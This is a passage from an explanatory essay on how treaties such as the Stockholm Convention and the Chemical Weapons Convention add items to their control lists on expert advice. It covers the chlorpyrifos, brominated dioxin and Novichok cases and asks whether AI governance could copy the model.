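# Treaty control lists that grow on expert advice, and whether AI could be governed the same way

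## What is a listing procedure, and what does listing change?

Many treaties that control production or trade list what they control in an annex, appendix or schedule (a control list). The main text sets out what member states must do about anything on the list. Governments can then add a chemical, a species or a drug without negotiating a new treaty, usually after a committee of experts has reviewed the evidence. The treaty's listing procedure is the set of rules for proposing, reviewing and deciding on a new entry.

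The main examples deal with very different dangers. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from where they were used. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has three schedules of toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them. CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, has three appendices of animals and plants. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 lists pesticides and industrial chemicals that a country should know about before allowing their import. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 lists substances that destroy the ozone layer, and the UN drug treaties list narcotics and psychotropic substances. The Stockholm Convention's list began with 12 entries, and the treaty's members, now 186, have since added more than 20, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's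 *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025).

The arrangement is appealing for artificial intelligence (AI) because nobody can name today all the capabilities or training methods that governments may want to restrict in five years. Whether it could work for AI depends first on how a listing affects the states subject to it.

### Two kinds of obligation

A procedural obligation is a duty to do something about information or process, such as report, notify, assess or consult. The *Rotterdam Convention* (2005 text, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization), for example, requires a state that bans or severely restricts a chemical at home to notify the treaty's secretariat within ninety days of the measure taking effect. This duty does not require the state to ban or restrict any chemical.

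A substantive obligation limits the activity itself through a ban, cap or phase-out. For example, Article 3 of the Stockholm Convention (text on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties) requires each member to eliminate its production and use of the chemicals in Annex A.

Procedural duties are easier to agree on early because of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British technology scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is young, governments know too little about its harms to write good rules. Once they know enough, so many people depend on it that rules are hard to impose. A listing procedure is meant to get around this by having negotiators agree early on the duty and the method of decision, and leave which items to list for later. It probably helps more with the first problem than the second, since a chemical still has makers and users when somebody proposes listing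 it.

### The four parts of a listing procedure

Any listing procedure must specify which items qualify (the criteria), who examines the evidence (the review committee), who decides, and how the decision affects a state that does not want to follow it (the legal effect).

The Stockholm Convention clearly has all four. To be listed, a chemical must persist, accumulate in organisms, travel long distances and do harm. A committee of 31 experts nominated by governments tests each proposal in stages. The Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting of all the member states, then decides, and a year after the official notice the listing binds every member that has not objected. The criteria are harder to change than the list. A three-fourths majority of those voting can add a chemical as a last resort, but changing the annexes that set out the criteria and the information a review must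 gather requires consensus.

Other treaties fill the four places differently, or leave one empty. The Centre for International Law's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973), a copy of the CITES text from a Singapore research centre, names no review committee. Its criteria are broad. Appendix I is for species threatened with extinction that trade affects or may affect, and Appendix II is mainly for species that could become threatened with extinction if trade went unregulated. A state submits a proposal at least 150 days before a meeting, the secretariat collects comments from other members and interested bodies, and the members vote. Appendix III needs no vote. Any state may add a species that it protects at home and for which it wants other countries' help, and the listing takes effect after 90 days.

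Under the CWC, an official and a political body examine proposed changes. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV*, the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, has 60 days to work out what a proposed change would entail, and the Executive Council, on which governments sit, has 90 days to make a recommendation. Rotterdam has an expert committee. For most chemicals, the committee begins its work when states in at least two regions of the world have given notice that they have banned or severely restricted the chemical. Developing countries, and those moving from planned to market economies, can also propose a pesticide formulation that is causing them problems in the field.

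### How a change to the list binds a state

The ordinary way to amend a treaty is slow because governments have to consent twice. Their delegates first adopt the amendment at a meeting, and then each government decides whether to ratify it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. An ordinary amendment to the Stockholm Convention takes effect only after three-fourths of the members, currently about 140, have ratified it, and it binds only the states that did. In the CWC, a single vote against an ordinary amendment blocks it, and every state that voted in favour must ratify it before it takes effect for anyone.

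A control list would be of little use if additions took as long as one amendment to the CITES treaty did. In April 1983, CITES members agreed at Gaborone, in Botswana, to let bodies such as the European Union join. The amendment came into force in November 2013, after two-thirds of the states that were members in 1983 had accepted it.

Some treaties therefore use simplified amendment, in which a change to a list binds members without each of them ratifying it. States seldom give up the right to refuse entirely, so most versions give members a way to refuse a change, and these ways differ in an important respect.

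Under the Stockholm Convention's normal opt-out rule, each member has one year from the official notice of a new listing to declare that it cannot accept it. A member that makes no declaration is treated as having accepted the listing. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annexes A and C to the Stockholm Convention* (2017) is one such notice, covering the flame retardant decabromodiphenyl ether and two other entries.

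A state can reverse that rule when it joins, by declaring that no new listing will apply to it until it ratifies that listing. Under this opt-in, a state that does nothing is not bound by the new listing. Canada joined on those terms. Six decisions that the COP took between 2011 and 2019 all came into force for Canada on 1 August 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022). The oldest took eleven years to apply to Canada, even though the listing procedure is meant to avoid waiting for ratification.

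Under CITES, a state can opt out of a change to Appendix I or II by entering a reservation within 90 days of the meeting that adopts it. After those 90 days, the change takes effect for all other members, and the state with the reservation counts as a non-member for trade in that species. Its traders still need paperwork to deal with CITES members, which may accept only comparable documents in place of permits from a non-member. Some reservations have come in after the deadline, and a CITES paper for the treaty's 18th conference deals with these. The Stockholm Convention forbids reservations, but a state that opts out of one of its listings ends up in much the same position as a state with a CITES reservation.

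Under two of the treaties, the CWC and the Rotterdam Convention, members cannot opt out of a change once it is adopted. If the CWC's Executive Council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved, and it normally takes effect for all members 180 days after notice of the approval. If any state objects, the full conference of member states decides. Under the Rotterdam Convention, the COP decides by consensus, and a new entry binds every member from a date set in the decision, according to the secretariat's *Amendments* page.

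These rules seem to reflect a bargain in which states accept majority voting on listings if they can opt out afterwards. Stockholm and CITES both allow opting out, and can adopt a listing by majorities of three-fourths and two-thirds respectively. Where states cannot opt out, they have more power to delay or block a listing before it is adopted.

The Montreal Protocol is an exception, but only for substances that its members have already agreed to control. In the original wording, on the website of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a two-thirds majority could adjust the controls on such a substance if the states in that majority accounted for at least half of total consumption. The adjustment bound all members after six months, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new substance requires an ordinary amendment, which states must ratify. UNEP's *Handbook for the International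 Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* records that members agreed on the amendment for bromochloromethane in 1999 and that it entered into force in 2002. That was quick compared with the Gaborone amendment.

### What listing triggers

Being on a list means something different in each treaty.

| Treaty and list | What a state must do once an item is listed | Kind of obligation |
|---|---|---|
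| Stockholm, Annexes A and B | Eliminate (A) or restrict (B) production and use | Substantive |
| CITES, Appendix I | Refuse imports for primarily commercial purposes; require import and export permits | Substantive |
| CITES, Appendix II | Require an export permit, after advice that the export will not harm the species' survival | Mixed |
| CWC, Schedule 1 | Keep within a one-tonne limit and permitted purposes; declare and accept inspection | Mixed |
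| CWC, Schedules 2 and 3 | Declare activities; accept data monitoring and inspection | Mainly procedural |
| Rotterdam, Annex III | Share information, decide on imports, respect other states' import decisions | Mainly procedural |

Listing a chemical for elimination under the Stockholm Convention still allows specific exemptions, which are named uses that stay legal after listing, usually for an initial five years. Under CITES, a state can issue an export permit only after its scientific authority advises that the export will not harm the species.

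Schedule 1 is by far the strictest of the chemical weapons schedules. The general rules are in *Article VI* and the numbers are in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, both on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may transfer them only to another member, and both sides must normally tell the OPCW at least 30 days ahead. Most production must take place at one small facility, in reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres. *Article VI* also provides for data monitoring and on-site checks for Schedules 2 and 3.

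### Does listing turn a procedural treaty into a substantive one?

None of these four treaties began by requiring only study and reporting and then came to impose limits as its list grew. It is still reasonable to hope that an AI treaty could develop this way. Governments that will not yet accept limits would first agree to study and report, and as evidence accumulated, new entries on the list would gradually introduce limits.

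From the start, the Stockholm Convention required governments to eliminate or restrict the chemicals on its lists, which had twelve entries, including DDT and PCBs. When CITES came into force in 1975, its appendices already covered all primates and all birds of paradise, along with big cats, crocodilians and whales, as Elizabeth Bennett of the Wildlife Conservation Society recalls in PBS's *Protecting Species Against Our Desire to Keep Them* (2025). In both treaties, governments settled the hard question of whether to limit anything at all before they used the listing procedure to add new entries.

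Chemical weapons are almost the opposite case, because the ban applies before a chemical is listed and listing mostly adds procedure. Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* completely bans developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons. Under Article II, any toxic chemical counts as one unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The schedules identify chemicals for verification. An unscheduled nerve agent is therefore already illegal as a weapon, and scheduling it adds declarations and inspections, plus quantity limits if it goes on Schedule 1.

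Rotterdam is the closest to a pure test, because it began with procedural duties and has a list that grows. Its duties have stayed procedural. Once a chemical is added to Annex III, each member has nine months to tell the secretariat whether it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them on conditions, and exporting states must ensure that their companies comply. A state that refuses must also stop imports from every other source and end production for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure to protect a domestic manufacturer. That is a substantive consequence, and a severe one for the manufacturer, but it follows from the importing state's own choice. A state that accepts imports without conditions can keep buying and using the chemical as before.

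One procedural treaty led to a substantive regime, but through a second treaty. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) obliged its members to do research, observe the ozone layer and exchange information. It mentioned controls only in general terms, as "appropriate" measures if an activity proved harmful. The convention had a simplified procedure for its annexes, with a six-month opt-out, but that procedure could not have imposed a phase-out because Article 10 confines annexes to "scientific, technical and administrative matters".

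The limits came with the Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987 (Centre for International Law, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1987). Its original terms included cutting the consumption and production of listed CFCs to half their 1986 level (EUR-Lex, *Montreal Protocol*). The protocol bound only the states that separately joined it. The whole step took two and a half years, which is fast for diplomacy, and required a new substantive negotiation.

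Lawyers call a treaty of the Vienna type a framework convention. Governments begin with loosely specified duties and fill them in later through protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals for AI treaties, some of which follow this model. In one of the proposals, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas suggest naming the likely protocols at the outset and setting a timetable for negotiating them, because they fear the convention would otherwise stay too broad. Their worry is fair, since a protocol needs new consent from each state, a step that a listing procedure lets governments avoid.

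In one sense, the claim still holds for a single item. Members added the insecticide chlorpyrifos to Annex A of the Stockholm Convention in 2025, as the convention's *Text of the Convention* (2025) records. While it was only a candidate, members' duties went little further than research, monitoring and exchanging information about it. Once a listing binds them, they have to end its production and use, exemptions aside. The listing turns a procedural duty into a substantive one for that chemical without a new treaty, because the ban has been in the text since 2001. An AI treaty that contained only a duty to report would have no ban for its list to extend, so each new entry would only add something to report. Negotiators would have to include limits at the start, while the evidence was thin, or seek a protocol later.

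## How does a chemical get onto the Stockholm Convention's list?

Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention sets out three rounds of expert review before the COP decides whether to list a chemical. The review committee first asks whether the chemical has the properties of a persistent organic pollutant. It then asks whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from its source to call for global action, and finally what governments could do about it and at what cost. Chlorpyrifos went through all three rounds between January 2022 and September 2024. Farmers in many countries still relied on it, so its case shows much of what can delay or weaken a listing.

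### The proposal and the screening test

Only a party to the treaty, meaning a member state or the European Union, can propose a chemical. The EU proposed chlorpyrifos in 2021, for example. Companies and campaign groups may attend and speak at the committee's meetings as observers, but they need a party to make a proposal for them. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate*, the secretariat checks that a proposal contains the required information and forwards it to the committee.

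The committee then applies the screening criteria in Annex D. A chemical must satisfy every row of the table below, by either of the routes given in that row.

| Property | Numerical test | Other evidence that can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough to justify review |
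| Bioaccumulation | Bioaccumulation or bioconcentration factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from living things |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, for a chemical that travels largely by air and whose case rests on its properties or on models | Worrying levels measured far from any source, or monitoring data that point to transport by air, water or migratory animals |
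| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that indicate possible damage |

A half-life is the time it takes for half of the chemical to break down. A bioaccumulation factor of 5,000 means the chemical's concentration in a fish is 5,000 times its concentration in the surrounding water. Log Kow is a laboratory substitute for that measurement. Chemists let the chemical spread between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves somewhat like body fat, and take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its concentration in octanol to its concentration in water. A value of 5 means the concentration in octanol is 100,000 times higher.

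The right-hand column makes the test looser than the numbers alone would, and under Article 8 the committee must also apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way". In January 2021, for example, the committee considered UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight. Members were unsure whether a chemical carried inside floating plastic and seabirds counts as undergoing long-range transport. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they passed it anyway and agreed to prepare guidance on the question for later cases.

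If the committee finds that a chemical fails the criteria, it sets the proposal aside. The proposer can resubmit it and, after a second refusal, take the matter to the COP, which may order the review to continue. The committee therefore cannot permanently block a proposal at this stage if enough governments want it to proceed.

Chlorpyrifos passed screening in January 2022. Two groups of industrial chemicals passed at the same meeting: medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs) and a family of long-chain fluorinated acids.

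### The risk profile and the precaution rule

If a chemical passes screening, the committee prepares a risk profile. Governments and observers send in the information Annex E calls for, including how much of the chemical is made and released, what happens to it in the environment, and how much people and wildlife are exposed to. A working group drafts the profile between the annual meetings. The committee then decides whether the chemical is likely, as a result of long-range transport, to cause significant harm "such that global action is warranted".

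Article 8 applies a precaution rule at this stage: "Lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding." Members therefore can't demand proof, but the committee must still find that significant harm is likely, and the rule doesn't specify how much evidence that requires. Two members can both accept the rule and disagree about whether a given set of studies is enough.

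Chlorpyrifos did not pass this stage at the first attempt. In September 2022 some members questioned how severe its effects were, and the committee postponed its decision. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *18th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2022), it was the only chemical under review that did not move forward that week. The committee adopted the risk profile in October 2023, so the doubts delayed it by about a year.

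### The risk management evaluation

In the third round, the committee turns from how dangerous the chemical is to what a ban would involve. Under Annex F, it considers information on possible control measures, alternatives and their costs, and the effects on health, farming and the wider economy. Members who accept the risk profile can still disagree sharply at this stage, as they did over chlorpyrifos in September 2024. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024) reports on that disagreement through the week of the meeting.

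Caren Rauert, the German member who had drafted the evaluation, reported that 42 countries had already banned chlorpyrifos and that alternatives existed for every use. Seven members concluded that the committee should recommend elimination with no exemptions. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, objected that the draft ignored requests for exemptions and what the alternatives would cost in developing countries. An observer from China said the alternatives cost three to four times as much as chlorpyrifos and worked less well. John Mumbo of Kenya wanted time for countries to test alternatives that nobody had studied in tropical conditions.

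The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, reminded members that a scientific body needs a scientific basis for an exemption, and cited written papers from China as an example. Mumbo asked how members could supply such papers if their countries lacked the capacity to produce them. The question was reasonable, because if exemptions depend on documentation, governments with large ministries are better placed to get them, regardless of what their farmers need.

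The committee recommended elimination, with exemptions for controlling locusts, cattle ticks, and certain pests on rice, citrus, peanuts and sugarcane, and for protecting the wood in building foundations from borers and termites. These exemptions are hard to reconcile with the finding that alternatives were available for all uses. The committee added that some countries might need more time to phase out particular uses.

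Two requests for exemptions failed. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon wanted one for cotton, an important crop there, and Bondi Nyuma Gevao of Sierra Leone wanted one for maize. The chair of the small group that had negotiated the text replied that the group had discussed both crops thoroughly and found affordable alternatives. Aoudou had his reservations recorded. Nyuma Gevao said that he represented 52 countries and that they might ask for the maize exemption at the COP. Dawson accepted that the COP could grant more exemptions, so members on the losing side already knew they could try again with governments.

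### What the COP did in 2025

The COP must take "due account" of the committee's recommendation and decide "in a precautionary manner", but it can decide differently. In 2025 it listed chlorpyrifos, the MCCPs and the long-chain acids in Annex A, as the committee had advised. The one-year opt-out and the opt-in rule then apply, so a listing can take effect on different dates in different countries.

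The COP also added exemptions that the committee had not recommended, and it amended the existing entry for UV-328 to allow a new use. When the committee met that autumn, Mumbo asked whether it would discuss the UV-328 exemption. Dawson answered that the COP had given the committee no mandate to do so and had already changed the annex.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that members and observers disagreed about this. An observer from South Africa said the COP had seemed to be undoing the committee's work, and called for stricter rules, including evidence that whoever asks for an exemption has assessed several alternatives. IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, said governments had added many of the exemptions "just in case" and nobody had justified them. Nosiku Munyinda, the Zambian member, also thought many were unjustified. But Aoudou welcomed the COP's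 flexibility, because he thought the committee had disregarded evidence for some exemptions the year before.

Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, offered a less political explanation. He said that several governments had looked into how their industries used the chemicals only after the committee had finished its recommendation, and that some sectors, such as defence, had not supplied information. If he is right, at least some of the late exemptions covered real uses that were reported too late for the experts to check. The conference timetable may have made this worse. Xiao recalled that most of the experts had attended only the first week, because the second was set aside for two other chemicals treaties.

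Outsiders cannot easily tell which exemptions were justified, because they were granted without the review and therefore without the evidence it would have gathered. The committee's work on another exemption gives an idea of what that evidence might include. Manufacturers use perfluorooctyl iodide, which the treaty lists, to make an ingredient for producing certain inhalers for lung disease. Seven parties have registered for the exemption, which ends in 2036 at the latest. In 2025 a federation of drug makers told the committee that its members used about 15 tonnes of the ingredient a year and estimated that less than six grams of the iodide escaped. Committee members asked how many companies were involved, in which countries, and whether anyone had studied the workers' exposure. They then agreed to seek more information.

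Exemptions do expire. The exemption for using PFOS, another fluorinated chemical, in fire-fighting foam was due to end in 2025, but the COP gave South Korea until June 2030.

Governments can also soften a listing through the wording of the entry. The MCCP entry has a threshold of 3% by weight for substances and mixtures. Several committee members said it was meant to make the amendment easier to ratify, while Kazuhide Kimbara of Japan said it reflected what producers could technically achieve. An Alaskan environmental group wants the threshold cut to 0.1%. Amit Raj, the Indian member, thinks the coming review should consider extending exemptions because the chemicals have so many uses.

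### The record, and two listings carried by vote

Governments have not yet rejected any of the committee's recommendations outright. In its report on the October 2025 meeting, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 22 recommended pollutants, all of them listed. It had given the same figure a year earlier, before the COP listed three more, so the current count should be 25 out of 25.

A perfect score might mean that governments defer to the science, or that the committee recommends only what governments are ready to accept, with enough exemptions to make acceptance easy. The score doesn't show which, because it leaves out every chemical still waiting in the committee. For example, it wasn't affected by the long wait for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, for which the committee agreed to draft a risk profile at its second meeting, in 2006, but didn't recommend listing until its twelfth, in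 2016.

Two cases that went to a vote are the best evidence that the procedure can overcome opposition. The committee is supposed to seek consensus, but when every effort has failed, it can adopt a recommendation by two-thirds of the members present and voting. It decided on the insecticide endosulfan by majority vote at all three stages: screening, the risk profile and the risk management evaluation. The COP listed it in 2011.

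In October 2014, the committee recommended listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, in Annex A, with an exemption for utility poles and their cross-arms, according to a report by two officials of Taiwan's environment agency (袁 and 許, 2015, *參加「聯合國斯德哥爾摩公約第10次持久性有機污染物化學品審議委員會(POPRC10)」*). India objected at the COP in May 2015, and the other governments voted the listing through. The vote stopped India from blocking the listing for everyone else but did not force a ban on India, which kept its right to opt out.

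### The brominated dioxins

The POPs Review Committee can vote but is reluctant to, and in 2025 this reluctance held up the only risk profile on its agenda. Switzerland had proposed listing a group of brominated dioxins and furans, along with versions that contain both bromine and chlorine. These chemicals form unintentionally when people burn waste in the open, recycle or mould plastics, or produce some flame retardants. The proposal was therefore for Annex C, under which governments reduce unintentional releases, according to the committee's *Second draft RP PBDD Fs and PBCDD Fs*. Chlorinated dioxins and furans have been on the list since 2001.

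Part of the trouble was the number of compounds. Bromine and chlorine atoms can attach to the basic molecule in different numbers and positions, so up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible, and scientists have data on only some of them. For many of the rest, the draft relied on read-across, which means inferring the properties of an untested chemical from those of a similar, tested one. Here the tested chemicals were mostly chlorinated dioxins. An observer from Austria defended the method, arguing that the brominated compounds bind to the same receptor in the body as the chlorinated dioxins and act in the same way. Xiao thought it could introduce uncertainties, and a Russian observer objected to using modelling in place of experiments.

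The evidence was also stronger for some variants in the group than for others. Andreas Buser, the Swiss member who presented the draft, said that variants with four to eight halogen atoms clearly met the persistence test. He said those with two or three probably did, and those with only one bromine atom probably did not. An American observer suggested narrowing the proposal to the variants with four or more, for which the information was sufficient. That looks sensible, and Buser was willing to review the scope. An expert body on AI would face a similar choice if it had tested a few models thoroughly and had to decide about many others built in much the same way.

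By the last day, however, the argument had moved to whether the evidence for long-range transport and for harm to human health was good enough. Three members objected: Raj, Xiao and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives. Raj quoted studies that called for more research, but they were not in the draft and no one else had reviewed them, so Dawson ruled that the meeting could not discuss them. Xiao found the evidence too weak, though he said he did not deny the transport or the harm. He pointed out that human cancer studies were lacking and that nobody had ruled out pollution from nearby sources. He also doubted the benefit of a listing, because controls on chlorinated dioxins already catch the brominated ones and monitoring them separately is expensive.

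Munyinda replied that the objectors had no evidence disproving either the transport or the harm, and that uncertainty was no reason to stop. Xiao answered that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the proposal to advance. The precaution rule leaves this question open, and the members argued about it for most of a day. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they asked one another how many studies a risk profile has to cite before it counts as conclusive.

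Seppälä seems to have made the stronger legal argument. The treaty requires significant effects on human health "and/or" the environment, so environmental harm alone would be enough for the proposal to go ahead, even with a gap in the human evidence. Dawson confirmed that reading, but it didn't change the outcome.

Dawson then suggested adopting the profile while continuing to collect information, and possibly revising the profile later. Fifteen members spoke in favour. Raj asked how the committee could adopt something without consensus, and what it would do if no new information arrived. Xiao opposed any vote, and objected to the chair listing the options because that might look like a vote. If only those fifteen and the three objectors had voted, the proposal would have had 83% support, above the two-thirds it needed. Dawson instead deferred the decision for a year. Raj had cited the delay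 over chlorpyrifos as a precedent.

*Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), by the BRS Secretariat, which serves the Stockholm Convention and two related treaties, gives a slightly different account. It reports that the experts agreed the chemicals met all the criteria for a persistent organic pollutant and lacked consensus only on whether global controls were warranted. This probably overstates their agreement, since the chair of the drafting group told the final session that members had not agreed on transport or on harm to health. By Buser's count, a single member disputed the health criterion. On either account, most of the committee wanted to go ahead.

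In *Chemical review panel delays action highly toxic substances threatening health and environment*, IPEN blamed "a few individuals" for the delay. The network has an interest in strict controls, but it also had its own evidence. Researchers had detected the chemicals in eggs from 26 countries and calculated that eating one egg from near an electronic-waste site in Ghana would exceed a person's tolerable intake.

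The deferral leaves the 2027 COP with no new chemicals to add. Every COP since 2009 has listed at least one, according to the Bulletin's analysis as quoted by its publisher, IISD.

The committee took up the brominated dioxins again in Rome on 21–25 September 2026, with a revised risk profile before it that had more information on the link between transport and human health, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. The agenda also included initial screening of two flame retardants used in plastics, one proposed by Norway and the other by the EU. The Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)* announces a briefing on the outcomes but does not give them. Even if the committee adopted the dioxin profile at that meeting, it would still have to complete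 the risk management evaluation, normally at its next annual meeting in autumn 2027. The COP meets every two years, so on the usual calendar governments could not list the brominated dioxins before 2029.

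## How was the chemical weapons list changed after the Novichok poisonings?

Unlike the Stockholm Convention, the CWC bans chemical weapons even when the chemicals in them are not on its list, so a new entry mainly adds declarations and inspections. Its members left the list unchanged for 23 years. They changed it after a poisoning in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The change took 600 days from formal proposal to entry into force. Eleven weeks later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a related agent that the new entries did not cover.

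### A general ban with a list attached

Article II of the CWC defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The definition applies wherever the chemical comes from and however it is made. Under the general-purpose criterion, any such chemical is a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

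The same substance can therefore be legal in a pesticide factory and a weapon in an army depot. The rule's weakness is that an inspector can find out what is in a tank much more easily than what the owner plans to do with it.

The three schedules make inspection manageable by picking out the chemicals most worth watching. The guidelines for sorting chemicals into them are in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*:

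| Schedule | Danger | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or it poses a high risk for another reason, such as a close resemblance to a chemical already on Schedule 1 | Little or none |
| 2 | It poses a significant risk because it is toxic enough to serve as a weapon or is important in making one | Industry does not produce it in large commercial quantities |
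| 3 | Somebody has produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or it poses a risk for another reason | Industry may produce it in large commercial quantities |

The guidelines list points that governments must "take into account", but set no numerical thresholds like the Stockholm Convention's half-lives. Commercial use counts for nearly as much as danger, so the strictest controls apply where they affect the fewest businesses. The guideline on resemblance covers a chemical that "can be expected to have" properties comparable to those of a listed one, so governments can put an agent on Schedule 1 before anybody has used it.

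### The procedure in Article XV

Paragraph 4 of Article XV generally reserves the treaty's quick procedure for administrative and technical matters, but it requires every change to the schedules to go through that procedure, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Under paragraph 5, the Executive Council's recommendation to adopt or reject a proposal stands if no state objects in time.

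If a state objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides on the proposal as a matter of substance. Under Article VIII of the convention, it does so by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not, so a single objecting state can delay a change but can't veto it.

If nobody objects, the whole procedure takes about a year. The Novichok case involved two competing proposals, and both met objections.

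| Step | Time limit | Joint proposal (United States, Canada, Netherlands) | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: reject |
| Objection | 90 days after the recommendation | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
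| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019: adopted | 27 November 2019: adopted in modified form |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notice | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

### What the experts knew before Salisbury

The OPCW had heard of the Novichoks long before anyone proposed listing them. In 2008 Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet scientist, published a book containing what he said were their chemical structures. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Director-General, discussed his claims in April 2011. The board's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) says that nobody had confirmed the claims and no other scientists had reviewed them.

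The board also found that the treaty's reporting rules would probably not have revealed a factory making the agents. Some of the chemicals in the book fitted an existing entry in Schedule 2, but states had to declare those only above one tonne, and the OPCW's staff had no record of any such declaration. The rest weren't on any schedule. Inspectors do check some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, as India's national authority for the treaty explains in *Fundamental Provisions*. But the declarations for those plants don't have to name the chemical, so they wouldn't have shown the staff whether a plant was making a Novichok.

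Eighteen months later, the board still had too little peer-reviewed information for a technical assessment, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012), which the board wrote for the treaty's 2013 review conference. The board took some comfort from the general-purpose criterion, which in its view covered "all potential candidate chemicals". But inspection teams could not analyse unscheduled toxic chemicals without sending samples to designated laboratories, and the board called this a weakness in detecting a return of chemical weapons.

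Peer review works badly as a standard for secret weapons, because the governments that know most about them have strong reasons not to publish. It is a sensible standard for pesticides, which companies sell and universities study. The board could ask governments for information but could not make them provide it. The board was honestly cautious, and its caution left the schedules unchanged until somebody used one of the agents.

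### From Salisbury to two rival proposals

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. The fullest account of what followed is *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), written for the UN's disarmament research institute by Alexander Kelle, who was a senior policy officer at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) until the end of 2019. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, and Russia rejected the accusation. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed the chemical that the British had identified, though the OPCW's report avoided the word Novichok.

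A second poisoning happened that summer in nearby Amesbury. Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*). Sturgess sprayed her wrists to test the scent, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later.

Diplomats had begun talking about the schedules in April 2018. Guatemala was the first to ask whether the incident might call for a change under Article XV. Two weeks later Russia suggested that the Director-General draft a change. Neither step started the procedure, because only a formal proposal from a member state can do that. Kelle thinks the governments concerned had not fully understood this. Six months passed before anyone made a formal proposal.

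In the meantime, the Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board for advice. The board reported in July 2018 that the open literature was still contradictory and that it could not verify any of the claims about the agents. It found no known commercial source or use for any of the chemical families it had examined. It recommended that governments consider new entries and asked them to share what they knew, in a way that would not help anyone make the agents. Russia was the only state to publicly acknowledge responding to the Director-General's own request for information. It sent scientific papers and patents that had featured in claims that Western countries invented the Novichoks. Kelle thinks those documents could not support such claims.

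The experts advised that listing was worth considering, but the most important evidence had come from samples taken after the attacks and from governments' own knowledge. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Diplomats who supported the proposal said the Salisbury agent belonged to one of these families. Six weeks later Russia submitted its own package of five groups.

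The Director-General saw no obstacle to the joint proposal but found that one of the five groups of chemicals in Russia's proposal did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1. The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on the last of the 90 days allowed. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. Sanders-Zakre (2019) reported in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* that this was the first change to Schedule 1 the Council had approved since the treaty took effect in 1997. In February the Council voted to reject Russia's proposal. The other four groups were acceptable, but Russia had submitted all five as a single package.

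### Two objections and a bargain

On 9 April 2019, a few days before the objection period ended, Russia objected to the joint proposal. The same day, Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's own proposal. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference in November.

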